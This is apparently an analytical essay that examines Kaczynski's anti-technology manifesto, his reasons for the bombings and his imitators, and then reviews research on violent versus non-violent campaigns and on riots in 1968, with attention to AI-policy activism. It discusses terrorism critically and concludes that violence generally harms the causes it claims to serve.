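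He argued against reform on several grounds. He said a complex economy has to regulate behaviour closely or production falls into confusion. He also said that when a decision affects a million people, each of them has on average a millionth of the say. Finally, he argued that the good parts of technology depend on the bad ones. Modern medicine, for instance, needs chemistry, computing and an industrial economy rich enough to pay for it.

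Kaczynski's most persuasive argument is about how technology takes away choices. Nobody had to buy a car when cars were new, he points out, but cities then spread out to suit drivers until many people could no longer reach work or the shops on foot. He argues that each invention can look like a clear gain to the person who accepts it, but together they leave people more dependent on distant organisations. He compares this to a strong man who demands his neighbour's land, settles for half of what he asked, and comes back later for more. In his view, reformers have to win every time, but they tend to relax after a victory while scientists keep working.

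Despite this argument, some limits on technology have lasted. Kaczynski listed the thinning of the ozone layer among dangers whose outcome nobody could foresee, but governments had already agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals responsible, and the layer is now recovering. The ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere has also held among the countries that signed it. Kaczynski anticipated this kind of reply, writing that the system might solve its environmental problems because it needs to survive, but that it has no such reason to preserve freedom.

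That answer relies on an unusual definition of freedom. Kaczynski says people are not free if a large organisation has power over them, however kindly or loosely it uses that power. Any law that protects people from technology needs a large organisation to enforce it, so by his definition no such law could make them free. His claim that reform is impossible therefore depends partly on this definition, and readers who would be satisfied with enforceable rights and fair elections have no reason to accept it.

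Kaczynski rules out reform and argues that revolution would be easier, because some people will sacrifice everything for the new world a revolutionary offers, while a reformer asks them to work hard just to avoid a loss. He wants revolutionaries to increase the strains on industrial society and spread an ideology with wild nature as its ideal. They would need a small, committed core rather than a majority, and would wait for a crisis. He does not want them to take over the government, because he expects that voters would vote out a green party that won an election and shrank the economy.

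Kaczynski admitted that many people would die if the system collapsed suddenly, because the world could not feed itself without advanced technology. He argued that a later collapse would be worse, and that freedom and dignity mattered more to him than a long life. He made no plans for what would follow, since he believed nobody could design a society in advance.

### Why he said he killed

Kaczynski's theory does not require bombs. He wrote that the revolution might or might not involve physical violence, and he gave a separate reason for the murders. He argued that an unknown writer could publish freely, but that other material would bury the work and readers would soon forget it. To make a lasting impression on the public, he wrote, "we've had to kill people".

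His private papers suggest that this was not his original motive. Sean Fleming's *Searching for Ecoterrorism* (2024) draws on Kaczynski's journals and letters, now held in university archives. In April 1971 Kaczynski wrote that his motive was simply personal revenge and that he did not expect to accomplish anything. Prosecutors quoted these lines as proof that his ideology was a cover. Fleming points to the rest of the entry, where Kaczynski wrote that he wanted revenge on the scientific and bureaucratic establishment for what was happening to freedom. His grievance was both personal and political, and his ideas help explain why he chose scientists and executives instead of people he knew and disliked.

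Fleming also doubts the defence's claim that Kaczynski was delusional. Kaczynski had sought help for depression, anxiety and insomnia, but there is little evidence of psychosis. But a wish to publicise a text explains the early bombs poorly, since he did not ask a newspaper to print one until seventeen years after the first, though it explains his 1995 threat much better.

### Jacques Ellul and the other sources

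Kaczynski took most of his criticism of technology from Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and law professor. In *The Technological Society* (1954), Ellul wrote about what he called technique, meaning every method people adopt because it is efficient, including advertising and administration as well as machines. He argued that technique had come to develop by its own logic, and that people adapted to it rather than the other way round. David Kaczynski said the book became his brother's Bible. Kaczynski himself remembered being delighted to find an author who said what he already thought.

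Fleming traces Kaczynski's psychological ideas to popular science. The power process and surrogate activities draw on the British zoologist Desmond Morris and the American psychologist Martin Seligman, who studied learned helplessness, the passivity that sets in when nothing a person or animal does makes a difference. Oversocialisation probably came from the French biologist René Dubos. Of the main ideas, only "wild nature" had an environmentalist source, the historian Roderick Nash. Fleming therefore classes Kaczynski as an anti-technology terrorist rather than an environmental one. A clean planet would not have satisfied him if people still managed it.

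Ellul himself rejected violence, so his diagnosis did not lead naturally to murder. According to The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society*, he was active in anti-fascist resistance groups and held unorthodox loyalties to both Marx and Christianity. Fleming found that before writing the manifesto, Kaczynski had read Ellul on technology, propaganda and revolution, but none of his books on anarchism. An admirer of Ellul writing for The Society Pages accuses Kaczynski of badly misusing Ellul's ideas.

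### Machines in the hands of a "tiny elite"

A few paragraphs of the manifesto deal directly with the danger of concentrated power. Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can. Society might then let the machines decide for themselves. He argues that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until the decisions were too complex for anyone to understand and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. He did not expect the machines to rebel or people to hand over power deliberately.

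Alternatively, Kaczynski argued, humans might keep control of the machines. Ordinary people might own a car or a personal computer, but a "tiny elite" would run the large systems. Unlike earlier elites, this one would no longer need other people's work, and it would have better tools for controlling them. A ruthless elite might exterminate everyone else. A gentler one might use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until the rest of humanity died out. Or it might look after people like pets, giving each person a hobby and treating anyone who was unhappy.

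The inventor Ray Kurzweil quoted these paragraphs in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), a largely hopeful book about people merging with their technology. Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, read them in a draft and was troubled. Readers learned who had written them only when they turned the page, Joy (2000) recalls in *Why the future doesn't need us*. Joy was a friend of Gelernter and had felt that he might easily be the next target. He called the bombings murderous and criminally insane, but admitted that he saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage.

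Joy's own main fear was that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology would produce things that could copy themselves, and that knowledge alone would let individuals cause destruction on a scale once limited to states. He saw Kaczynski as an example of the danger, and thought the world lucky that he had been a mathematician instead of a molecular biologist. Joy wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) answered that these developments were inevitable, and he preferred ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. The two men disagreed sharply about the future of technology without threatening anyone.

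Kaczynski's forecast resembles Rose Hadshar's much later argument that people lose their leverage once nobody needs their labour. But he wanted to end industrial society and was willing to let power become more concentrated along the way, a position most opponents of concentrated power would reject. He thought the difference between a democratic industrial society and a dictatorship was small compared with the difference between either of them and a society without industry. He accepted the risk that a failed revolution would leave dictators in charge of the technology. He even suggested that dictators might be preferable, because they run things badly and their systems would be more likely to break down.

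### Can the diagnosis be right and the means wrong?

Some academics have treated Kaczynski's argument as worth answering, even though he was a murderer. *Technological Slavery* (Kaczynski, 2010) reprints the manifesto with essays and his letters to David Skrbina, a philosopher at the University of Michigan–Dearborn who wrote the introduction. Skrbina, himself a critic of technology, holds that people should judge the argument on its merits, whatever they think of its author. The political scientist James Q. Wilson disagreed with the argument but found it careful and clear enough to have come from a very good graduate student.

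In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, the philosopher Ole Martin Moen (2018) concludes that the Unabomber's argument relies on highly implausible premises. He rejects its conclusion that people should end industrialisation, by terrorism if necessary. But he takes some of the worries about new technology seriously, and notes that philosophers who favour technological progress, such as Nick Bostrom, have come to share them. He recommends managing the dangers through proposals like theirs. He also thinks philosophers should expose the faults in ideas that have already led to deadly violence, because those ideas may do so again.

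Even if Kaczynski's whole diagnosis were correct, it would not show that collapse would leave people better off, or that killing a shopkeeper or a lobbyist would bring it closer. His own principles count against both claims. He held that nobody can predict the results of a large change to society, which must include the change he wanted. He also wrote that revolutionaries could not bring down the industrial system unless it was already failing for its own reasons. The murders could therefore serve only as publicity, and his theory of technology does not address whether killing for publicity is morally permissible.

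Some victims objected to the attention the ideas received. In *Drawing Life*, Gelernter complained that journalists treated the bomber as an interesting thinker rather than as a murderer. Gelernter, whom the bomb injured, shared some of the bomber's concern and had published his own doubts about where computers were leading. Skrbina's position and Gelernter's are compatible up to a point, because people can discuss a claim about technology through Ellul's books, without making a celebrity of the man who killed to advertise it.

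### Readers without a revolution

The campaign succeeded in getting attention. No large newspaper would have given eight pages to an unknown recluse who had hurt nobody. Fleming reports that the manifesto has been translated into more than a dozen languages. Kaczynski kept writing in prison. *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016) argues at greater length that people cannot control how a society develops, and sets out how a revolutionary movement should organise itself.

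But he had wanted lasting persuasion. Al-Gharbi says that few people read the whole text in 1995 and that few wanted revolution in the prosperous years that followed. The bombs also put off some of the thoughtful readers he most hoped to persuade. The political theorist Michael Weinstein ignored the manifesto at first because his training had taught him to distrust ideas that gain attention through force. He read it only after a student and a colleague urged him to. Ellul and Joy both reached large audiences with similar warnings without using violence, although each had the kind of professional standing that Kaczynski had given up.

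Kaczynski's campaign achieved none of the policy changes he wanted. It did not lead to limits on computing or genetic engineering, and both advanced quickly in the years after his arrest. ETA's killings over the Lemóniz nuclear plant, by contrast, at least coincided with a halt to the work. The owners of that one site could stop building, but nobody had the power to end the whole way of life Kaczynski opposed.

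Kaczynski's bombings also exposed peaceful critics of technology to suspicion and ridicule. In Fifth Estate's *The Unabomber and the Future of Industrial Society*, an anti-technology writer recalls that his co-workers used to tease him about being the Unabomber, and reports that the FBI's hotline received at least 20,000 tips before the arrest. Fleming describes how conservative commentators used the manifesto against environmentalists, and one compared it to a book by Vice President Al Gore. In 2012 the Heartland Institute, which disputes mainstream climate science, put Kaczynski's face on billboards in Chicago to mock people who believed in global warming. The Society Pages says he helped some of the enemies he had set out to destroy.

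The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) complained that sensationalists had also seized on the Kaczynski quotation in Joy's essay, whose subject was the risk of future technologies. These examples show how opponents and journalists used the association, but not whether it changed many minds. Guilt by association could also backfire. Heartland's billboards caused such an outcry that the institute soon withdrew them.

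Even John Zerzan, an anarchist writer who opposed civilisation itself and became one of Kaczynski's strongest defenders, objected that parcel bombs could easily kill children or postal workers. Kaczynski later broke with Zerzan because Zerzan also cared about racism and sexism. He tried to turn the radical environmental group Earth First! towards attacking technology as such, but gave up. By 2016 he was telling followers to keep separate from both environmentalists and anarchists, and to work with environmentalists only where it served the campaign against technology.

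### People who cite Kaczynski

Kaczynski's closest imitators appeared in Mexico. In a passage quoted by UnHerd, Fleming describes Individualidades Tendiendo a lo Salvaje (roughly "Individualists Tending towards the Wild"), which began sending bombs to scientists in April 2011, 15 years after Kaczynski's arrest. The group and its offshoots have since claimed attacks in Mexico, Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Greece. Fleming calls Kaczynski's campaign a harbinger, and the group's attacks are the clearest sign that his bombings had a lasting influence on the use of violence.

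Kaczynski's effect on environmentalists is less certain. Barnett, in *20 Years Later*, treats the manifesto as an attempt to rouse environmental extremists to act alone or in small cells. Fleming replies that the ideas are not environmentalist, and that radical environmental groups have largely kept to sabotage and civil disobedience. His first point does not rule out influence, because people can be inspired by a writer whose ideas came from somewhere else. His second point is stronger. He cites a study of 11,562 illegal acts linked to the environmental and animal rights movements between 1973 and 2010, which recorded only four fatal attacks. Three were Kaczynski's, and the killer in the fourth, who shot a Dutch politician, said he had acted to protect Muslims.

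The far right has also drawn on Kaczynski's writing. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *Ted Kaczynski, Anti-Technology Radicalism and Eco-Fascism* (2022) reports that Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, had copied parts of Kaczynski's manifesto into his own. The white supremacist who killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in 2022 quoted Kaczynski's attacks on the left. Those passages are easy to reuse because they make sense without the argument about technology. Kaczynski also has admirers on the American online right who have hurt nobody, and the New Statesman (2023) saw no reason to worry about them for now.

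Kaczynski rejected these followers. In a 2020 essay he called ecofascism an aberrant branch of leftism, and he had already told a correspondent that only fools pursued nationalist goals. He believed that racial conflict encourages the growth of technology because each side seeks a technological advantage over the other. He had killed three people so that the public would remember his message, but he could not control which parts of it people used.

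## Do violent or non-violent campaigns against governments succeed more often?

Political scientists have studied hundreds of campaigns against governments, mostly *maximalist campaigns*, which try to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence. Their goals were almost as ambitious as Kaczynski's, but unlike him they had followers. Since 1900, non-violent maximalist campaigns have succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. Scholars dispute whether non-violence caused the difference, and both kinds have failed more often since about 2010. These studies usually define violence as organised armed force against people, so we can learn little about sabotage from the results.

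### Why rulers need other people

The theory behind much of this work comes from Gene Sharp, an American political scientist who published *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* in 1973. Sharp argued that rulers have no power of their own. A dictator cannot personally collect taxes, run railways and guard prisons. Other people do that work, out of habit, belief, self-interest or fear, and if enough of them stop, the dictator's orders have no effect. Threats do not remove this dependence, because the dictator also needs people to carry out the punishments. Sharp listed 198 methods of non-violent action and recommended them mainly because he thought they worked.

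Writers in this tradition call the groups whose cooperation a ruler needs *pillars of support*. In a 2025 lecture, *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements*, the Harvard political scientist Erica Chenoweth listed the armed forces, police, business leaders, state media and civil servants as pillars. A movement has to make enough people in these groups unwilling to keep cooperating, but it does not have to convert the ruler.

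Serbia in 2000 is a standard example. Slobodan Milošević lost a presidential election that September and tried to stay in office. He resigned after coal miners and other workers went on strike and, on 5 October, hundreds of thousands of people filled the centre of Belgrade. According to Chenoweth, police outside the parliament were ordered to fire on unarmed demonstrators and pretended not to hear. Activists listening on stolen walkie-talkies knew that the order had been given and that nobody had obeyed it.

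Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) instead places the police outside the presidential palace, and reports that some officers later explained that they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin in the crowd. An officer who refuses orders alone can expect punishment, but he has much less to fear if he expects his colleagues to refuse too. A huge crowd from every part of the country makes refusal easier because it suggests that the ruler is about to lose and probably includes people the officers know.

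By the same reasoning, non-violent resistance should work less well when the soldiers have no ties to the protesters. Bahrain's monarchy survived a mass uprising in 2011 with help from Saudi troops.

### The study of 323 campaigns

Chenoweth was initially sceptical of civil resistance. At a 2006 workshop, the case for it relied mostly on famous successes, and Chenoweth, then finishing a doctorate on terrorism, kept thinking of failures such as Tiananmen Square. Maria Stephan, another political scientist at the workshop, challenged Chenoweth to design a test.

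Stephan and Chenoweth compared 323 violent and non-violent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 in their 2008 article *Why Civil Resistance Works*, which they expanded into a book of the same name in 2011. Almost all the campaigns were maximalist, meaning that they sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. Their database, NAVCO, left out movements for social and economic reform, including the American civil rights movement. It also left out spontaneous riots, because a campaign had to be a continuous series of actions with recognisable leaders and a political goal.

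They found violent and non-violent campaigns in different ways. For the non-violent list, they searched the academic literature, checked each case against other sources and asked experts which campaigns were missing. They took most of the violent campaigns from a database of wars that required at least 1,000 battle deaths. They classed a campaign as violent if it used a significant amount of violence and as non-violent if it was mainly or entirely peaceful.

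A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. Campaigns that won major concessions, such as local autonomy instead of independence, counted as limited successes. All others counted as failures, including those still under way in 2006. In later work, Chenoweth counts a campaign as a success only if it wins within a year of its peak. Harvard Magazine notes that India's independence movement is only a partial success by that rule, because Britain took longer to leave.

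Non-violent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time, and violent ones 26 per cent. Stephan and Chenoweth explain the gap partly by participation. Many people who would never join a guerrilla army will join a boycott, because it takes less physical courage and raises fewer moral doubts. A larger movement can disrupt more of the economy and has ties to more of the ruler's supporters. Those supporters are also more willing to bargain with opponents who are not trying to kill them. A government can easily justify shooting armed rebels, but shooting unarmed protesters may turn the public and its own officials against it, an effect scholars call *backfire*.

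The evidence for these explanations is uneven. Where governments responded with force, Stephan and Chenoweth found that non-violent campaigns were more than six times as likely as violent ones to succeed fully. Non-violent campaigns therefore seem to have withstood repression better than violent ones, but repression did not improve their chances of success.

Soldiers or police defected in 52 per cent of successful non-violent campaigns and 32 per cent of successful violent ones, and non-violent campaigns were far more likely to win when such defections occurred. Stephan and Chenoweth had expected non-violent methods to make defections more likely, but they found no statistically significant link. They suggested that their measure missed civil servants and other officials who changed sides, as in many of the revolutions of 1989. They also warned that their study's design could not establish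 cause and effect. It recorded each campaign once, at its peak, so it could not show whether soldiers deserted a strong government or one that was already falling.

To study causes more closely, they examined three countries where people had tried both methods. Indonesia invaded East Timor in 1975, and guerrillas fought back from the mountains. By 1980 the Indonesian army had crushed the armed resistance, and nearly a third of the population was dead. Xanana Gusmão, a surviving commander, crossed the island on foot to consult people, and later created a resistance front open to people of any party. From the late 1980s its underground activists organised protests in East Timor, Indonesia and foreign capitals. In 1989 young people shouted independence slogans at a mass that Pope John Paul II held in Dili, the East Timorese capital. The East Timorese voted for independence in 1999.

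The peaceful campaign clearly achieved more than the war had. But Indonesia's dictator, Suharto, had fallen in 1998 during an economic crisis, and some guerrillas had stayed in the mountains throughout. *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns*, an excerpt from Stephan and Chenoweth's book, describes a similar contrast in the Philippines, where communist guerrillas never took power but mass protest brought down Ferdinand Marcos in 1986. Burma's non-violent uprising of 1988, however, failed. Comparing campaigns within one country removes many differences between them, but the opponent's strength can still change from one decade to the next.

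### The 3.5 per cent figure

In a 2013 talk in Boulder, Colorado, Chenoweth said that no government in the data had survived a campaign in which at least 3.5 per cent of the population took part at its peak. This simpler finding became better known than the study itself. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social political change* (2019), Chenoweth said that this proportion "guarantees" success. American activists took up the number after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. In the United States, 3.5 per cent of the population would be nearly 12 million people.

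Chenoweth no longer presents the 3.5 per cent figure as a guarantee of success. *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2020) describes it as a fact about past movements that might not hold for future ones. Bahrain's uprising failed although more than 6 per cent of the population had joined it, and Harvard Magazine gives Brunei as a second exception. Most successful non-violent campaigns never reached the threshold.

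Reaching the figure may also be a sign of a movement's strength rather than its cause, since people are more willing to join a movement that seems to be winning. An enormous crowd may appear because a government is already collapsing. In a passage quoted by the Commons Library, an online collection for activists, Chenoweth calls such a crowd the tip of the iceberg because many more people usually support the movement without taking part. A campaign that gathered the same number for one afternoon, without organisation or wider sympathy, would have little reason to expect the same result. On the Harvard podcast PolicyCast, Chenoweth said there was no evidence that protests succeed on their own.

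### Why both kinds of campaign now fail more often

Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the count to 2019. Among the 565 campaigns that had begun and ended since 1900, 51 per cent of the non-violent ones succeeded outright, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. The success rate of non-violent campaigns fell from about 65 per cent in the 1990s to less than 34 per cent since 2010, while that of violent campaigns fell to 8 per cent. Since then, non-violent campaigns have been about four times as likely to succeed as violent ones, compared with about twice as likely over the whole period.

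At that time Chenoweth mainly blamed changes in the movements. Average peak participation had fallen from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent after 2010. Social media allowed organisers to gather crowds at short notice without building an organisation that could sustain a strike or negotiate. More than half of the non-violent movements of the 2010s also had a violent fringe, up from about a third in earlier decades.

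By the 2025 lecture, Chenoweth was putting more weight on what governments had learned. This explanation fits the figures better in one respect, because overreliance on street marches cannot explain why armed campaigns also became less successful.

Governments now work hard to prevent defections. They tell police and soldiers in training that protesters may put flowers in their gun barrels and that foreign enemies are behind the gesture. Rulers pay their inner circle in advance, purge officers they distrust and split the security forces so that a mutiny in one part does not spread. They also use men in plain clothes for some of the repression. Some governments call on allies. Russia sent troops to Kazakhstan, and Belarus sent security advisers to Venezuela.

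Controlling information also helps governments. They buy or close news outlets, spread false stories and watch activists online. Chenoweth describes how the authorities in Myanmar cut off the internet to stop people organising, then restored it when they wanted news of an atrocity to spread fear. Many governments now avoid public massacres, which might backfire, and jail selected activists for terrorism or treason instead. They also encourage divisions between social groups and send agents into movements to provoke violence. They would have little reason to provoke violence if they thought it made a movement more dangerous to them.

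The high success rates of the 1980s and 1990s may also have been unusual. In *Only a Moment in Time?*, Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026) examined whether dictatorships were more likely to become democracies during a mass campaign for democracy, or in the two years after one, than at other times. They let the effect vary over the period from 1900 to 2019 and found a clear effect only from the early 1980s to the mid-2010s, with a peak just before 2000. To test whether a few famous victories explained the peak, they relabelled random successes as failures. They had to relabel more than 20 before the peak noticeably flattened.

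Dahl and colleagues found a longer-standing link between protest and the removal of individual leaders, which held through most of the twentieth century but also disappeared around 2010. A century-long average therefore overstates a non-violent campaign's chances today. Violence still does not look like a better route to democracy, because they found no evidence in any period that violent campaigns made a democratic transition more likely. Young protesters in several countries have won victories more recently, but the Harvard Kennedy School considers it too early to know whether these will bring lasting change.

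Campaigns for reform have also become less successful. In the lecture, Chenoweth reported results from work with Sooyeon Kang on movements for causes such as higher wages, civil rights and environmental protection. Over the past two decades, a growing share of these movements have been defeated. The share that won everything they wanted stayed roughly flat, but fewer won significant concessions. Chenoweth gave no percentages for this decline.

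*The Major Episodes of Contention (MEC) data project* (Chenoweth and Kang 2026) describes a dataset, released in May 2026, of 2,734 episodes of protest and rebellion from 1955 to 2018. Each episode lasted more than a week and involved at least a thousand people. The dataset includes both reformist and maximalist campaigns, so researchers can now compare the two, but it ends before the recent protests about AI began.

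### Is the advantage real?

The success rates are reliable only if the list of campaigns is complete. Historians will notice a failed rebellion that kills a thousand people, but a peaceful movement that the police crush in its first month may leave little trace. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledged this bias as the major limitation of their study.

The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq looked for missing cases in Latin America. He found 13, of which 11 were non-violent, according to *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak, 2023). Only three of those 11 had succeeded, which is close to the success rate for armed campaigns. Chenoweth accepted that the first version of the data had missed some cases, but replied that Lehoucq might have used different criteria for inclusion. In their book, Stephan and Chenoweth had also run a test that counted half of the violent campaigns as failed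 non-violent ones. Violent campaigns still did not succeed more often, though this simple test did not account for other differences between the campaigns.

Dworschak therefore returned to the book's regression models, which estimate the effect of non-violence while allowing for factors such as a country's population and how democratic its government was. Dworschak could reproduce the numbers. In three of the eight models, however, the printed table marked the effect of non-violence as highly significant when it was not statistically significant. A footnote in the book explained that the mark referred to non-violence and the number of participants taken together.

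Dworschak then took the most complete model in which non-violence still had a statistically significant effect and added hypothetical failed campaigns, based on real ones the model had left out because of missing data. Adding one such failure usually made the effect no longer significant.

This shows that the estimate is fragile, but not that the true effect is zero. The original result was significant only by a lenient test, and the model covered just 134 campaigns. The model also compared campaigns with the same number of participants, which removes much of the effect if non-violence works mainly by attracting more people. When Dworschak took participation out of the model, the estimated benefit grew, and it took more missing failed campaigns to overturn it, but unmeasured differences between campaigns could still have produced it.

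Popularity is probably the most important of those differences. Strikes and marches need many people, so a movement with wide support can choose them, while a small or persecuted group may take up arms instead. Non-violent campaigns would then win more often even if their methods made no difference. Chenoweth replies that the advantage remains after allowing for the type of government, its military capacity and its use of repression, but none of these measures how popular the cause was before the campaign began.

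In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) found that some results in the book were misreported and that others changed after modest adjustments to the models. They concluded that comparisons across countries do not clearly support claims of a large advantage for non-violence, but they found no evidence that non-violence backfires. In August, Chenoweth and Stephan defended their position in a working paper, "Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong", listed in Chenoweth's *Data Projects*.

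Other critics object to dividing campaigns into violent and non-violent at all. South Africa's African National Congress used both methods, and about 40 per cent of the non-violent campaigns in Chenoweth's 2020 count had a violent fringe. Dahl and colleagues note that NAVCO identifies violence largely by organised armed conflict, so it can miss clashes with police and damage to property. In Serbia, for example, protesters stormed the parliament and set part of it on fire on the day Milošević lost power, but the campaign appears in the data as a non-violent success.

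The political scientist Alexei Anisin wants a separate category for *unarmed violence*. The encyclopedia article *3.5% rule* summarises his view that people with sticks, stones and burning cars were pivotal in some revolutions. He also argues that NAVCO leaves out both failed non-violent uprisings and successful violent ones. Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin defended the field against his criticisms, and Anisin replied in *Reinforcing Criticisms of Civil Resistance* (2021) that unarmed violence can help a campaign succeed.

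Anisin's criticism means that 53 per cent is not the success rate of strictly peaceful movements. It is harder to show that the rioting helped. Serbia also had a disputed election, a strike and an enormous crowd, any of which might have been enough without the fire. Chenoweth argues that armed violence at the edges of a movement usually harms it, because the government can then punish everyone in the name of public order. Chenoweth and Shay (2022), in *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, found that non-violent campaigns have come to involve more incidental violence and have succeeded less often. The violence may have caused some of the failures, but people may also have turned to it because peaceful methods were failing.

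The critics have weakened the claim that non-violence is twice as effective, but neither Dworschak nor Crabtree and Holbein concluded that armed campaigns do better. Even if the two methods were equally effective, non-violence would still have advantages. Chenoweth and Shay found that non-violent campaigns suffered far fewer deaths in proportion to their size, and Harvard Magazine reports Stephan and Chenoweth's finding that non-violent campaigns were ten times as likely as violent ones to lead to democracy within five years.

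### Does terrorism work?

Most violent campaigns in these data were insurgencies or civil wars, with organised fighters who often held territory. Small groups that attack civilians differ from these campaigns, and Stephan and Chenoweth did not compare terrorism directly with civil resistance.

Max Abrahms, another political scientist, studied 28 groups that the American government had listed as foreign terrorist organisations. He compared their stated aims with what they had achieved and found success in only 7 per cent of cases, a figure that Stephan and Chenoweth also cite. The few successes belonged to groups that mostly attacked military targets. Abrahms argues that this is because people judge a group's aims by its actions. When a group kills civilians, the public concludes that the group wants to destroy their society, even if its demands are limited, and sees no point in compromising.

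A low success rate does not prove that terrorism was the wrong choice for these groups, since a weak organisation facing a powerful state might have failed with any method. Virginia Page Fortna addressed part of this problem by comparing rebels in civil wars who used terrorism with rebels who did not. The wars involving terrorism lasted longer, which suggests that terrorism may help a group survive, but the rebels who used it were less likely to achieve their main political goals. Rebels who are already losing may be more likely to use terrorism, which would exaggerate the difference in success rates.

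Some scholars think terrorism works more often than this. Robert Pape, who studies suicide attacks, argues that they have pushed democracies into giving up territory. The economists Eric Gould and Esteban Klor found that attacks in Israel made people living nearby more willing to accept territorial concessions to the Palestinians, but that attitudes hardened again once violence passed a certain level.

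The disagreement depends partly on what counts as success. ETA never won an independent Basque state, so a count based on main goals would record it as a failure and miss the suspension of work on the Lemóniz nuclear plant after ETA murdered the chief engineer. Terrorists sometimes get a narrow concession from an opponent able to grant it. Pape's examples involve territory, which a government can give up by withdrawing its troops. But no single company or government can stop the development of a technology everywhere, and if one gave in, the others would gain an advantage.

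### From toppling governments to changing technology policy

Campaigns about AI usually seek a law, a treaty or a change in company behaviour, so evidence on reform movements is more relevant to them than the 53 and 26 per cent figures. Reform can be easier to win because the people in charge can agree to it and keep their jobs. But people may be less willing to make sacrifices for reform than to bring down a dictator. Studies of maximalist campaigns cannot show which of these differences matters more.

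Most AI campaigning happens inside ordinary politics. Stephan and Chenoweth define non-violent resistance as action outside the usual political channels, a definition that excludes lobbying, lawmaking and elections. Their data therefore do not cover campaigns like ControlAI's in Britain, which has persuaded legislators to sign a statement. Strikes by AI engineers, consumer boycotts and blockades of company offices are closer to what they studied.

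Democratic government probably improves the odds for peaceful campaigns. On a scale of democracy from −10 to 10, Stephan and Chenoweth found that each additional point was associated with a 23 per cent rise in a non-violent campaign's chances, against about 7 per cent for a violent one. Few of their campaigns took place in well-established democracies, however, so the pattern may not hold at the top of the scale. In a democracy, attacks also affect elections and public support, which a count of toppled governments does not measure.

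The idea of pillars of support applies more easily, because an AI company needs engineers, investors, customers, chip suppliers and permission from the state. Harvard Magazine reports work by Chenoweth, Zoe Marks and Andrew Hocking suggesting that a movement with very few participants can set off a cascade of defections if it chooses the right groups to win over. That is encouraging for small campaigns such as PauseAI and Stop AI, which are nowhere near 3.5 per cent of any country's population. But a company may be able to replace an engineer who refuses to work on a project, so it faces a different problem from a regime whose soldiers refuse to shoot.

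The violent campaigns had organised fighters and still succeeded only 26 per cent of the time, so their success rate does not show what a lone attacker could achieve.

The research on toppling governments would matter most if a small group had already used AI to take control of a state. Opponents would then have to try to overthrow the new rulers, and their chances would depend on whether those rulers still needed human soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to obey.

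## How does violence change support for a cause in a democracy?

People who want a new law on AI need to win over voters and politicians, so their chances depend partly on how the public reacts when someone on their side turns violent. Most of the relevant research concerns racial protest in the United States and climate protest in Britain. It suggests that violence usually reduces sympathy for a movement among people who don't already support it, although it has sometimes won local support or concessions. Most of the studies count both attacks on people and property destruction as violence, so they can't show whether sabotage alone would do a cause less harm.

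### Rain and the riots of April 1968

Comparing places with and without riots can mislead. If white voters in a city are already turning against civil rights, black residents may riot out of frustration, and the riot will appear to have caused a change that began before it. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) used the weather to avoid this problem.

After the murder of Martin Luther King on 4 April 1968, 137 violent protests broke out across the United States. Rain keeps people off the streets, and where it falls does not depend on local politics, so which areas had riots was partly a matter of chance. Researchers call this a natural experiment because it resembles a medical trial in which patients are given a new drug at random.

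Wasow first used rainfall around each county in the week after the murder to predict whether a violent protest would occur within 100 miles. He then tested whether counties with a higher predicted chance of such a protest voted differently in that November's presidential election, allowing for their 1964 vote and for differences in income, education and population. He looked at counties that were at least 90 per cent white, where the overall result gave a fair picture of how white people voted.

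On this estimate, a nearby violent protest lowered the vote share of the Democrats, then the party of civil rights, by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points. Wasow repeated the test with rain from the days before the murder and from later in April, when few protests took place. Rain in those periods did not predict the vote, which makes it less likely that rainy counties voted differently from dry ones for reasons unrelated to the protests.

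The method works only if rain affected the vote solely through the riots. In *Rain, rain, go away*, Mellon reviewed 289 studies that used weather like this and identified 194 possible ways for the assumption to fail. In April 1968, for example, rain may also have kept people away from peaceful memorial marches. Neighbouring counties also share their weather, so they are not separate tests. The statistician Andrew Gelman made this objection to rainfall studies of protest in *When do protests affect policy?* (2017), and thought that data on 2,758 counties might amount to only five or ten independent cases. When Wasow compared counties without using rainfall, the loss was only 1.6 to 1.8 points, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

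Wasow could not use the rainfall method for peaceful protest because his data include only 18 peaceful black-led protests in the four weeks after King's death. He followed the same counties through the elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972. In mostly white counties, a peaceful protest nearby in the previous two years was associated with a Democratic gain of about 1.6 points, and a violent one with a loss of 2.2 to 5.4 points. This comparison controls for permanent differences between counties, but organisers may have chosen places that were already becoming more sympathetic.

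Newspaper coverage may explain why peaceful and violent protests had different effects. Wasow collected 3,213 articles about a random sample of protests. The word "march" was about two and a half times as common in articles about peaceful protests, and "shot" was about three times as common in articles about violent ones. When police attacked peaceful marchers, reporters still wrote mainly about rights. Civil rights leaders had counted on this, and chose to march in Birmingham and Selma, Alabama, partly because they expected the hot-tempered local police chiefs to react in ways that would shock white moderates.

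Wasow also simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the April riots. Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat, beat Richard Nixon in about 75 per cent of them. This result deserves less weight than the estimates behind it, because the simulations assume that King was not murdered but the rest of the campaign went ahead unchanged.

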